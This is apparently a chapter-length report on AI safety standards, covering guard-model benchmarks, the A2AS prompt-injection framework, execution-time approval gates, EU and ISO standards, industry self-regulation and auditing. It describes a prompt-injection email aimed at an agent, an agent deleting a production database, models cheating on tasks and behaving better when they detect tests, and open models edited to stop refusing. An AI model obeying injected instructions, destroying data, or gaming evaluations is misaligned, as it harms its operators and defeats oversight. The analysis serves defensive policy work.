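Local rules are a harder test. For *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used AI to extract safety rules from 17 laws and official policies, then wrote requests that break or obey those rules in 13 language settings. They also wrote harder versions, in which the violation is less obvious. The table compares some of the guards' results with their average F1 on six older multilingual benchmarks.

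| Guard | Plain violations caught | Harder violations caught | False alarms on plain safe requests | Average F1 on older benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabelGuard-7B (the team's own) | 99% | 97% | 6% | 0.82 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 94% | 72% | 27% | 0.71 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 67% | 21% | 22% | 0.77 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 44% | 4% | 6% | 0.69 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 34% | 3% | 3% | 0.60 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0.57 |

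The top two guards had an advantage because they received the relevant rule with each request. The others had to rely on the general categories from their training. BabelGuard had also trained on similar data, and it raised false alarms on 19% of the harder safe requests, while gpt-oss-safeguard raised none. The comparison is unfair, but it suggests that a guard can't be expected to enforce a rule it has never been given. OpenAI's moderation service did passably on the older benchmarks but caught almost nothing on this one.

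No guard is best at every task. *PGuard* (2026) found that one guard was best at judging multilingual requests and another at judging the answers. In *RePolicy* (2026), Llama Guard 4's scores on six tests of agents' behaviour ranged from 12 to 60. A standard that required one guard for every purpose would make some products less safe than they could be. A flaw in that guard would also expose every product using it at once, much as Heartbleed exposed many web servers.

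*PGuard* compares ordinary guards with "native" ones, which use the internal signals of the model they protect. On requests that combined text and images, the best native guard reached an F1 score of 0.788, against 0.509 for Llama Guard 4. But a native guard needs access to the model's internals and has to be fitted to each model. This is another obstacle to a shared standard, since the most accurate guards will be the hardest to share if native guards continue to outperform ordinary ones.

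### A billion requests

Even a very accurate filter makes many mistakes when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service receives a billion requests, of which 10,000 are harmful. Its filter catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest. It will miss 100 harmful requests and block about a million harmless ones, so only about 1% of the requests it blocks are harmful.

This problem doesn't show up in benchmarks because so many of their examples are harmful. In Wu and colleagues' test, 57% of the prompts were unsafe. The same imaginary filter would have an F1 above 0.99 on a test where half the requests are harmful, but only about 0.02 on the billion real requests.

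Real guards perform well below the imaginary one. With the error rates of the best guard on Wu and colleagues' prompts, the service would block about 91 million harmless requests and miss about 960 harmful ones. Some guards raise far fewer false alarms. In tests for the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), Llama Guard 3 flagged only 0.06% of ordinary requests, which would mean about 600,000 false alarms for this service. But it caught only 34% of plain violations in Zhao and colleagues' test, and at that rate it would miss 6,600 of the 10,000 harmful requests. The two rates come from different sets of requests, so combining them is only a rough guide, but they suggest that Llama Guard 3 avoids false alarms partly by letting many harmful requests through.

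A second check can reduce the number of harmless requests blocked. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers, then passes the requests they flag to a slower model that reads the full policy. If the second model correctly clears 99% of the harmless requests it receives and keeps 99% of the harmful ones blocked, the number of harmless requests blocked falls from a million to about 10,000, while the number of harmful ones missed rises from 100 to 199. The slower model processes only about one request in a thousand. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the two models will often misclassify the same requests.

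Whoever writes a standard would also have to weigh refusing harmless requests against answering harmful ones. With a single check, a service refuses about 101 harmless requests for each harmful one it stops. Most people would accept that to prevent help with a biological weapon, but not to prevent insults. The standard would therefore need separate limits for each hazard, and someone would have to negotiate them.

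### A2AS and the instructions an agent reads

*A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) goes further than guards and describes a security layer for AI agents "similar to how HTTPS secures HTTP". Its contributors, who include employees of Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and JPMorganChase, want it to become an industry standard.

A2AS addresses a basic weakness of language models, which receive their owner's instructions and outside material in one stream of text. An agent that reads a stranger's email may treat a sentence in it as an order. A2AS combines five controls:

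| Control | What it does | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour certificate | Lists the tools, files and other resources the agent may use | Software that blocks everything else |
| Authenticated prompt | Attaches a hash to each input, so that changes show | Software that checks the hash |
| Security boundary | Puts tags around text from users and tools | The model's respect for the tags |
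| In-context defence | Tells the model to distrust the tagged text | The model's obedience |
| Codified policy | Adds the application's own rules, such as "don't send emails" | The model's obedience |

Suppose a company gives an agent read-only access to its email, and a stranger sends a message instructing the agent to forward the customer list. The last three controls should lead the model to ignore the message. If they fail, the certificate still works, because the software around the model has no permission to send anything. The certificate is the part of A2AS most like TLS, since it holds regardless of the model's output. The hash check is also exact, but it proves only that nobody has altered the text, so a malicious email can still pass it.

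Neelou and colleagues admit that models may interpret the written defences differently and that small models may not follow them reliably. They write that the defences greatly reduce successful attacks, but report no tests of A2AS and leave benchmarking to later work. Neelou told Help Net Security, in *A2AS framework targets prompt injection and agentic AI security risks*, that A2AS could have mitigated several real incidents, including one in which Replit's coding agent deleted a production database. A certificate without permission to delete would have prevented the deletion, but so would ordinary access controls, which engineers have used for decades.

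A behaviour certificate in A2AS also provides less assurance than the word "certificate" suggests. A CA checks the applicant before signing a web certificate, but an agent's developer can issue a behaviour certificate for its own product, or the company using the agent can sign one. This works for a company restricting its own agents, but gives outsiders very little assurance. Wallarm, the security company where the first two authors work, already sells a product based on the idea. According to Wallarm's *Behavior Cert*, the product compares an agent's behaviour with its certificate and reports any difference to the operator.

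### Stopping an action at the last step

The Futurium post that calls itself "The HTTPS of AI Governance" puts the control somewhere else. *A Framework for Execution-Time AI Governance* would let an AI system compute whatever it likes but would stop the result from taking effect until a separate system had approved it. The check happens at the last moment before an action becomes irreversible, such as when a bank settles a payment. The approving system holds a cryptographic key that the action needs, so the AI application can't ignore a refusal. (The call for a blockchain comes from a reader's comment beneath the post, and isn't part of the original proposal.)

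A more detailed version of the same idea appears in Das's *Technical Enforcement of the EU AI Act and Global AI Laws* (2026), a draft he submitted to the IETF. For a payment, it would work roughly like this:

1. The AI system proposes to transfer €8,500 to a certain account. Software writes the proposal down in a fixed form, with the amount, recipient, purpose and expiry time, and computes a hash of it.
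2. A protected checker compares the proposal with the rules in force. One rule might require human approval for any transfer above €10,000.
3. If the proposal passes, the checker issues a permission that works once and only for that hash.
4. The payment system computes the hash again, checks the permission and the current rules, and makes the transfer.

If a faulty or malicious program changes the recipient after the second step, the hash no longer matches and the payment system rejects the payment. If the checker is unreachable, the payment does not go through. This design is sound for actions that pass through one gate. The bank that runs the payment system could require it of every AI company whose agents move money, which would give it an enforcement point like the browser in that narrow setting.

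HTTPS still depends on trust, although the post claims it "made trust unnecessary". For example, the browsers of Gmail users in Iran accepted DigiNotar's forged certificate. Execution-time checks would need trust too, because somebody has to write the rules and run the checker. Das leaves it to regulators and companies to decide what the law requires. He proposes the system only for critical uses such as power grids, satellites and defence, because it would be too rigid and expensive elsewhere.

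Neither text reports a working system or a test. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and this one expires in March 2027 unless somebody renews it. Das also has a financial interest. In *Solving the Cross-Border Paradox* (2026), he discloses pending patents on related designs and promises free use for governments and the public interest, with "fair, reasonable" terms for commercial users. Even reasonable fees would hinder adoption. Let's Encrypt spread partly because a hosting company could add it to millions of sites without paying anyone.

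The larger limit is that a machine has to be able to evaluate the rules. A checker can determine exactly whether a transfer is above €10,000. But whether advice to a depressed teenager is harmful has no exact answer, so the checker would have to rely on a guard model, which makes errors.

### Can anyone define "safe"?

The main objection to a shared safety layer is that nobody can say exactly what it should verify. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made this case in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), arguing that whether an output is safe depends mostly on how somebody uses it. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, and the text may be identical in both cases. The harmful part may be a link that the fraudster adds afterwards. They conclude that most defences against misuse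 belong outside the model, for example in the recipient's spam filter.

People also disagree about how to label the same text. Zhao and colleagues asked native speakers to label a sample of their test, and the speakers' labels matched the official ones 81.6% of the time. *GLiGuard* (2026), which introduces another guard, found that the official label was debatable in many of its apparent false alarms. A guard could score 100% on such a test only by reproducing its mistaken labels too.

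Some of these disagreements are easier to fix than others. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes three causes. Some labellers misunderstand the task and mark a safe answer as unsafe because the question was alarming. Others face a vague policy, which may not say what to do about hypothetical scenarios. Still others hold different values, for instance about whether factual information on sexual behaviour is harmful. Better instructions would help with the first two, but a standards committee could settle the third only by choosing a side. TLS spread in both Stockholm and Riyadh without requiring such a choice, whereas a choice acceptable in one city might not be acceptable in the other.

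Supporters of standards can reply that a standard could cover only a few narrow hazards that most governments and companies already agree on, such as sexual images of children or instructions for making listed chemical weapons. The results for gpt-oss-safeguard give this some support, since the model caught 94% of plain violations when given the exact rule. Narayanan and Kapoor's email example is also less persuasive here, because few people have an innocent use for detailed weapon instructions.

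This reply seems right but incomplete. Even a narrow rule has disputed cases, such as when a chemistry lesson becomes an instruction, and the guard will make errors on them. A short list also leaves out fraud, bad medical advice and emotional manipulation, which probably affect far more people. Attackers could turn to whatever the standard left out, as they did with RPKI. A safety layer for a few narrow hazards would be worth having, as long as nobody presented it as proof that a product was safe.

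### One rule of behaviour for every model

A guard can be shared because it sits outside the model. A common rule for models' own behaviour would have to be built into each company's training, and the companies have published different rules. OpenAI's Model Spec sets up a chain of command that ranks the company's rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models relies more on the model's judgement and keeps absolute prohibitions for a short list of extreme cases. Both forbid serious help with weapons of mass destruction, so a common rule could start with narrow hazards here too. Beyond those hazards, an evaluator can test a ranking of instructions by giving the model two that conflict, but good judgement is much harder to test.

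Even if every developer accepted the same rule, someone would still have to decide how closely a model must follow it. Suppose an outside group gives agents from three companies the same tasks, and company A's agent cheats in 1% of runs, company B's in 8% and company C's in 50%.

A limit of 5% would pass only A's agent, so the other two companies would have little reason to vote for it. An agent that cheats on 1% of tasks would still cheat 10,000 times in a million tasks. The result would also apply only to the models tested, since another model from the same company could behave quite differently.

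A good score can also be misleading, because a model may behave better when it detects a test. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to cut emissions during official tests, but a model can learn similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it. Some models already show signs of detecting evaluations. The score alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a low cheating rate is real or partly an effect of the test.

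Secret test questions, like those MLCommons uses, stop developers from training on the answers, but a model can still detect that a question looks like a test. Evaluators can make their scenarios more realistic or examine records of real use, which costs more and raises privacy problems. Browsers don't have this problem when they check servers, because a server that detects the check still can't produce a signature without the private key.

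### When the user controls the model

All of these controls depend on somebody other than the user running the model. A user who runs an open-weight model can leave out the guard, delete the tags, skip the approval step or change the model itself. Wu and colleagues needed harmful answers for their benchmark, so they downloaded edited versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Google's Gemma-4-E4B from a public website. The editors had suppressed the models' tendency to refuse while leaving their other abilities largely intact.

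Attestation could prove to a customer which model a company is running, but someone running an open-weight model privately on their own computer doesn't have to provide that proof. The developer also can't withdraw the model through an update, as browser makers did with DigiNotar's certificates. If the developer finds a dangerous flaw, it can publish a safer version, but the old copies will still work.

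How much this matters depends on what the model can do. The two edited models are small, and removing refusals from a weak model may expose little that isn't already in a library. The best open-weight models are much stronger and only months behind the leading closed ones. A shared layer would therefore delay access to the most dangerous abilities for some time, until models without the layer had them too.

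Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company because the largest models need expensive hardware. Hosts could run a common guard, much as web hosts installed Let's Encrypt certificates for customers who hadn't requested them. That would protect many ordinary users, including teenagers and companies with careless developers. But someone set on misuse could avoid the guard by running the model on rented bare machines, or by using a model small enough to run at home.

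## 2023 to 2026: Standards bodies and auditors for AI safety

A filter has to judge every message, so even a small error rate produces many mistakes. An audit examines a system or company in advance and produces a document that others can rely on. Since 2023 several organisations have tried to standardise what these documents mean across companies, and three of the biggest AI developers now want their own body to do this.

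### What an ISO certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, was the first international standard for certifying how a company manages AI. It requires a written AI policy, named people in charge, a process for assessing risks and effects on people, internal audits and regular reviews by top management. An annex lists 38 controls, and a company that leaves one out has to explain why. A company that passes an outside audit gets a certificate that normally lasts three years, with a check every year.

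A product standard would instead set requirements for the AI system itself. Suppose a bank uses a system that rejects 5% of creditworthy applicants. An auditor working from a management standard asks whether the bank has a way to notice such errors, who is responsible for them and what that person did. An auditor working from a product standard measures the error rate and compares it with a limit. The bank could pass the management audit with a poor system if it had recorded the problem and had a plan for it, or fail with an excellent system because nobody kept records.

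DigiNotar held a management certificate when an intruder took over its servers. Such a certificate still has one advantage for AI, because it covers a company's procedures, which change more slowly than its models, and so doesn't go out of date with every release.

The companies that build the most capable models have also written their own safety frameworks, which set out what dangers they test for and how they will respond. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares these frameworks with international risk management standards and finds that they agree in some areas and differ in others. A certificate for one is therefore only partial evidence of compliance with the other.

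### Europe's standards are late

The EU's AI Act needs standards for systems as well as for companies. It puts heavier duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit, but it states many of these duties in general terms. For example, a high-risk system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The Act leaves most of the detail to harmonised standards.

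The European Commission asks two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write harmonised standards for the EU's AI Act. Experts sent by national standards organisations agree on a text. The Commission checks it against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Any company that follows the standard then gets a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators have to assume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they find evidence that it doesn't. A company can choose not to follow the standard, but then it has to show regulators in some other way that its system meets those requirements.

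Presuming that companies comply with the law if they adopt the standard is a good way around the bootstrapping problem that held back web encryption, because each company gains legal certainty as soon as it adopts the standard, even if none of its competitors do. The risk is that regulators presume too much. Dutch law gave DigiNotar a similar presumption, and the regulator set it aside only after hackers broke into the company's systems.

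A finished standard can also reduce outside scrutiny. Companies assess their own systems for most of the high-risk uses on the Act's list. For certain biometric systems, such as face recognition, a company may do this only if it has fully applied the harmonised standards; otherwise it must bring in an outside assessor.

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by the end of April 2025, but they missed that deadline. In October 2025 they adopted emergency measures, such as publishing a standard straight after a successful vote on the draft instead of holding a second vote, and aimed to finish by the end of 2026. But the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, so companies would have had to comply before the standards explaining how to do so were available.

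The Commission therefore proposed a delay, and an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Industry had asked for more time for other reasons too, but the missing standards were the strongest argument for delay.

The committee couldn't just copy ISO/IEC 42001, because that standard lets each organisation set its own objectives and decide which risks to accept, whereas the Act is meant to protect the health, safety and fundamental rights of people outside the organisation. Some delay is also normal in standards work. The IETF took about four years to develop TLS 1.3, but the web could keep using TLS 1.2 in the meantime, while high-risk AI had no earlier standard to fall back on.

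### Appia and reusable evidence

In June 2026 a new group, the Appia Foundation, set out to close the gap between general standards and the checks an assessor performs. The Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts it, lists thirteen initial members. Three of them, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, develop AI models, but Anthropic and Meta aren't on the list. Siemens, Schneider Electric, Omron and Mitsubishi Electric make industrial equipment, Ericsson builds mobile networks, Arm designs chips and Mastercard handles payments. The other three, Nemko, Naaia and Armilla AI, help companies assess or manage AI risk.

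Appia plans two layers of specifications. One sets out requirements and guidance, and the other gives assessors test criteria and methods. Both consist of modules, so that a company uses only those that fit its role. The evidence is then supposed to travel down the supply chain. For an AI assistant that helps factory engineers repair machines, it might work like this:

1. The developer of the underlying model has it assessed against the modules for models, which might include resistance to instructions hidden in documents.
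2. The developer passes the evidence to the company that builds the assistant.
3. That company has only its own additions assessed, such as the tools the assistant can use and the limits on them.
4. The factory receives both sets of evidence and checks how its own staff will use the product.

Sharing evidence about a model's safety could save a lot of money. Suppose it costs $1 million to assess a model and $20,000 to assess the parts that a product maker adds. If the makers of 500 products use the same model and each assesses it separately, the total cost is $510 million. If they share one assessment of the model, the total is $11 million.

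But the model may behave differently inside the product. A model that ignores hidden instructions in emails may still follow one in a repair manual, and a new tool gives it new ways to do damage. The evidence needs to come with the conditions under which it holds. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what an assessment of a frontier model should disclose: the exact system tested, the tools it could use, the methods testers used to bring out its abilities, the resources they had and the checks they made on the results. A product maker could compare those details with its own set-up and retest whatever differs. If the original assessment was wrong, though, all 500 products would inherit the mistake, much as web servers inherited Heartbleed from OpenSSL.

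Appia's membership is promising in one respect. Siemens, Mastercard and Schneider Electric buy AI or build it into their own products, so they could refuse suppliers that have no evidence. The Linux Foundation notes that business partners already ask for such evidence in contracts. Insurers might also apply pressure. Armilla's chief executive hopes that shared criteria will let underwriters price AI risk. That would work best for losses a customer can claim for, such as a faulty repair, and much less well for harm to strangers that nobody can trace to a particular chatbot.

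Some members also have a commercial interest in more assessment, since Nemko sells testing and Naaia sells compliance software. That gives them little incentive to keep the list of modules short, though it isn't a reason to distrust them. Appia launched with a white paper and had yet to publish its specifications, so nobody could test whether evidence carries over from a model to a product as planned.

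### A self-regulator for frontier AI

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI would deal with the most capable models. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suggested the idea in July 2026, when he called for an American organisation to test the most powerful systems before release. The Straits Times quotes him as saying that it would need substantial funding, which would come mostly from industry. On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight.

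According to Stan, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first sought a body under federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese account of The Information's report, attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

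The plan gives the authority four main tasks:

- supporting outside tests of models before release
- writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- turning the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices
- setting the qualifications that independent auditors need.

The working group hadn't decided whether the authority should also test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing. Some members doubted that CAISI had the resources for increasingly complicated tests and wanted to add tests of their own.

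The AI companies have borrowed FINRA's model of an industry body but, for now, left out the state's role in it. US law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join FINRA, which can fine members or force them out of the business. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, keeps FINRA from abusing this position by approving its rules and hearing appeals against its penalties. Stan notes that nobody has set out the AI authority's enforcement powers. A developer that disliked a finding could presumably resign and accept some bad publicity.

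The authority may also struggle to find people who are independent of the companies. 李 reports that the candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation group METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises CAISI. Some of the candidates hadn't been approached, so these may only have been ideas. Both know the subject very well, but METR would presumably want the authority's approval as an auditor, and OpenAI is one of the companies the authority would judge. The field is so small that most people with the right expertise will have similar connections.

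Membership was also unsettled. The working group didn't expect Meta or most developers of open models to be among the first companies assessed, but their models could come under the standards later if they passed a capability threshold that the authority would set.

These details come from September, and the companies still have until early 2027 to meet their own target. OpenAI has separately promised to build a voluntary effort with other frontier developers "with or without government support". That makes a launch more likely, but it doesn't settle what the authority would do to a member that broke the rules.

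### What OpenAI has proposed

Three days before The Information's report, OpenAI published a plan for international standards. The plan mainly addressed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over more of the work of developing their successors. *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) describes three areas the standards could cover: measuring how much research AI does autonomously inside a company, setting rules for when a human must review automated research, and creating a common way to classify and report incidents. CAISI would work with similar institutes in other countries and with national industry bodies.

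OpenAI says these standards would not be "licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements". Each government would decide whether to put them into its own law. This makes the plan easier for countries to accept, but it leaves the standards without an enforcement point unless governments add one.

The first area also needs a definition that OpenAI hasn't settled. If AI writes 95% of a company's code and runs 80% of its experiments, but a person chooses every research question, one assessor could call that research 95% automated and another human-led. The rule on human review has the same problem, because a reviewer who approves a thousand experiments a day is technically in charge but can't be reading much. Incident reports are probably the easiest of the three to standardise, since companies can agree on severity levels and deadlines without agreeing on what a safe model is.

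In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had proposed a stronger mechanism, an American-led forum that would make AI technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Access to the best models would be the reward for compliance, a little like a place in a browser's root store. But this incentive would mostly influence the customers of AI companies. Altman also wanted the forum to govern the developers, who already have the models and so wouldn't need to comply to get access to them.

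On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, writing that society should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in a piece of the same title, quotes their two principles. The first calls for "evolving limits" of this kind. The second would allow progress past each capability threshold only after a demonstration that "sufficient safeguards are in place". Downes, who writes about education and technology, reads this as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

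That is too harsh, since a company that accepts the second principle at least concedes that it might have to stop. But neither principle defines the first threshold, what safeguards would be sufficient or who would decide. If each company judges its own safeguards, the principles add little to the companies' existing safety frameworks.

### A number for the limit

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had offered a possible measure earlier in November. It uses pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that really came next, the loss over N tokens is

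loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

For example, if a model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.28 to the correct tokens, its loss is about 0.69. A lower loss means better predictions. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which here is about 2, so the model is roughly as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's proposal that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One example of a milestone is a successor to today's monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, though he doesn't know what they will be. He leaves the first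 limit to an industry standard.

This is closer to TLS than most ideas about AI safety, because two honest engineers with the same model and text would get the same number. But comparing models requires dividing the loss by a unit that is the same for each. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900, but one splits it into 1,200 tokens and the other into 1,500. Their losses per token are 0.75 and 0.60, so the second model appears much closer to a limit of 0.5, although neither is better. Dividing by the number of characters would fix this. If the passage has 5,000 characters, both models score 0.18.

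A fair comparison would also need a text that neither model had seen in training, and somebody would have to confirm the result. Companies rarely release the raw model from the first stage of training, so outsiders usually can't measure its loss.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which included Anthropic's loss curve, a kind of data companies seldom share. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss doesn't depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. Two models with the same loss could therefore have very different abilities by the time they are released. A company that stopped at the limit could also keep making its model more capable without changing its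 loss.

Pachocki's reference to "other measurements" presumably allows for this. Adding them would make the limit a better guide to what a model can do, but it would also bring back the arguments over benchmarks that a single number was supposed to avoid. Loss measures capability, not safety, so the milestone that lets companies pass the limit would need a separate safety test, which is harder to write.

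### AI auditors and certificate authorities

Whatever the standard requires, someone has to check that a company meets it. The table compares a certificate authority (CA) with two kinds of AI auditor.

| Question | CA on the web | ISO/IEC 42001 auditor | Assessor of a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The website, or sponsors for free certificates | The company under audit | No common rule; developers, donors or governments |
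| Who approves the checker? | Browser makers, who also require audits | A national accreditation body | Nobody in general; the planned authority would set qualifications |
| Who can strike it off? | Each browser maker, for its own browser | The accreditation body | No one formally, but a developer can refuse access |
| Are findings public? | Certificates go into public logs | The certificate usually, the full report rarely | It depends on the agreement with the developer |
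| Does the thing certified stay still? | Mostly, and certificates expire quickly | Fairly well, since procedures change slowly | No; the developer may replace the model within weeks |

Who pays the auditor matters less than one might expect. Certificate authorities (CAs) also take money from the websites they certify. DigiNotar exposed the weak incentives this creates, yet the system has become much more reliable since then, mainly because browser makers can remove a CA from their lists of trusted CAs. Browser makers don't need the CA's business, and their own users suffer if it is careless.

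An outside group can test a public frontier model as any customer can, but it needs the developer's permission to see the training process, internal monitoring or an unreleased version. A group that publishes embarrassing findings may worry that it will lose future access. That worry can affect its work even if the developer never makes a threat.

OpenAI's recent pilot shows how much outside assessment depends on the terms of access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangements cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found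 that the pilot appeared much more restrictive.

Some restrictions are reasonable. An assessor who leaves with a model's parameters or details of an unpatched weakness could do more harm than the audit prevents. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already asked in September for time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers routinely give software companies such time, but they can usually publish when it runs out, even if the company objects. Assessors need the same freedom for their findings to be worth much.

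An approved auditor should therefore have a right of access that doesn't depend on one company's goodwill. The Standards Authority could provide this if members had to admit any auditor it assigned and paid from a common fund. But the developers would still finance the fund, and without a government or another outside party involved, they could rewrite the rules together.

The last row of the table is probably the hardest to fix. Suppose a thorough assessment takes eight weeks and the developer releases a new version every six. Each report would describe a model that the company had already replaced, and a three-year certificate would span about 26 versions. Shorter lifetimes work for web certificates because a CA can repeat its check in seconds. An AI auditor could repeat automated tests on every version and save the full assessment for large changes. The standard would then have to define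 a large change, and developers would have a reason to keep their updates just below that threshold.

### Should companies write the rules?

The first argument for private standards is that the people who best understand frontier models mostly work for the companies that build them, and a private body can hire them without being bound by government pay scales. A private body can also work across borders. No government runs the IETF or the CA/Browser Forum, yet their rules apply in countries that agree on little else. Governments, meanwhile, have started overlapping projects through the G7, the EU, the UN and national institutes. CEPA, a Washington think tank, calls these efforts "a cacophony rather than solutions".

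In the EU, CEN and CENELEC were slow because many parties with different interests had to agree. Certificate rules used to change slowly for the same reason, until browser makers began to act without waiting for a vote. Supporters also tend to assume that private bodies are faster, although CEN and CENELEC are private organisations. A standards authority with three founders could certainly be quick, but largely because so few people would have to agree.

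That worries its critics. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who gets to write them. Bill Gates has said that self-regulation isn't enough for AI, and Stan also lists the former Meta executive Nick Clegg among its critics.

The rules can favour the founders even if the founders mean well. Suppose the authority requires a test before release that costs $2 million. That adds 0.2% to the cost of a model that took $1 billion to develop, but 20% to the cost of one that took $10 million. A company's size also affects how much it can take part in standards work. OpenAI says it takes part in nine standards groups and similar bodies, including the ISO committee on AI and Appia, and few start-ups could spare staff for even two or three.

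Testing before release matters more for open models, because developers can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. Leaving open-model developers out of the first round would therefore omit some of the cases where testing is most useful, but including them under rules that their competitors wrote would give them good reason to complain. A threshold based on capability rather than on who made the model would be fairer, provided that open-model developers had a say in where it was set.

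Competition law is a further complication, because rivals that agree to hold back their products may be breaking it, even if they mean well. Kaplan describes Pachocki's limits as something companies could adopt individually, which may avoid this problem. But a company that adopts a limit alone has no assurance that the others will stop. Governments could provide that assurance, or at least allow the companies to agree on a limit.

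Some decisions also look technical but aren't. Suppose an AI system screens 100 job applicants from group A, of whom 50 are qualified, and 100 from group B, of whom 20 are. In both groups it accepts 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones. Its error rates are the same for both groups, but 40 of the 45 people it accepts from group A are qualified (89%), compared with 16 of 24 from group B (67%). An employer who notices this may start to distrust everyone the system recommends from group B. The system would pass a fairness standard that requires equal error rates but fail one that requires equally reliable recommendations. Because a larger share of group A is qualified, no system that accepts both qualified and unqualified applicants can meet both standards.

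Choosing between the two is a question of fairness that parliaments normally debate, but a committee that few citizens have heard of could settle it in a harmonised standard. European courts have recognised part of this problem. They treat harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in March 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that there was an overriding public interest in access to several that had been available only for a fee. Access alone does not give citizens a say in what the standards require.

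Technical bodies could sensibly decide how to measure something, while elected bodies decide what result is good enough. OpenAI's September proposal suggests a similar division, since governments would choose how to use the measurements. This works well for incident reports, where engineers can define the severity levels and a legislature can set the deadline. In the hiring example, it works only if the committee publishes both measures, because reporting just one would make the choice for the elected body.

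## 2023 to 2026: Attempts to make AI safety standards compulsory

Governments first asked AI companies for voluntary commitments. On 21 July 2023 the White House announced commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to Federal Times' *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden’s AI safeguards* (2023), the aim was to make sure AI products are safe before release. The companies' promises included letting outside experts test their models and finding ways to mark AI-made content. Eight more companies signed that September.

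The commitments carried no penalties and had few measurable terms. A company could say it had kept its promise on testing whether it had let two outsiders try a model for an afternoon or spent six months on tests.

### Duties in Europe and in American states

The EU's AI Act turned similar promises into law. Since August 2025, companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU have had to document them. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a voluntary code of practice that describes one way to comply, but Meta refused.

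For the first year, the European Commission could not enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model, order changes and, if necessary, make a developer withdraw the model from the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

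A Carnegie Endowment report, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), explains the thinking behind SB 53. Companies know most about their own models, so the law lets them design the safeguards and gives the state information to check their claims and write better rules later. But California can punish a company only for breaking its own framework, not for writing a weak one, so a cautious lawyer might advise keeping the framework vague.

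The reporting duty also depends on the company noticing the incident. A 15-day deadline that starts at discovery wouldn't have made Anthropic find its models' break-ins any sooner.

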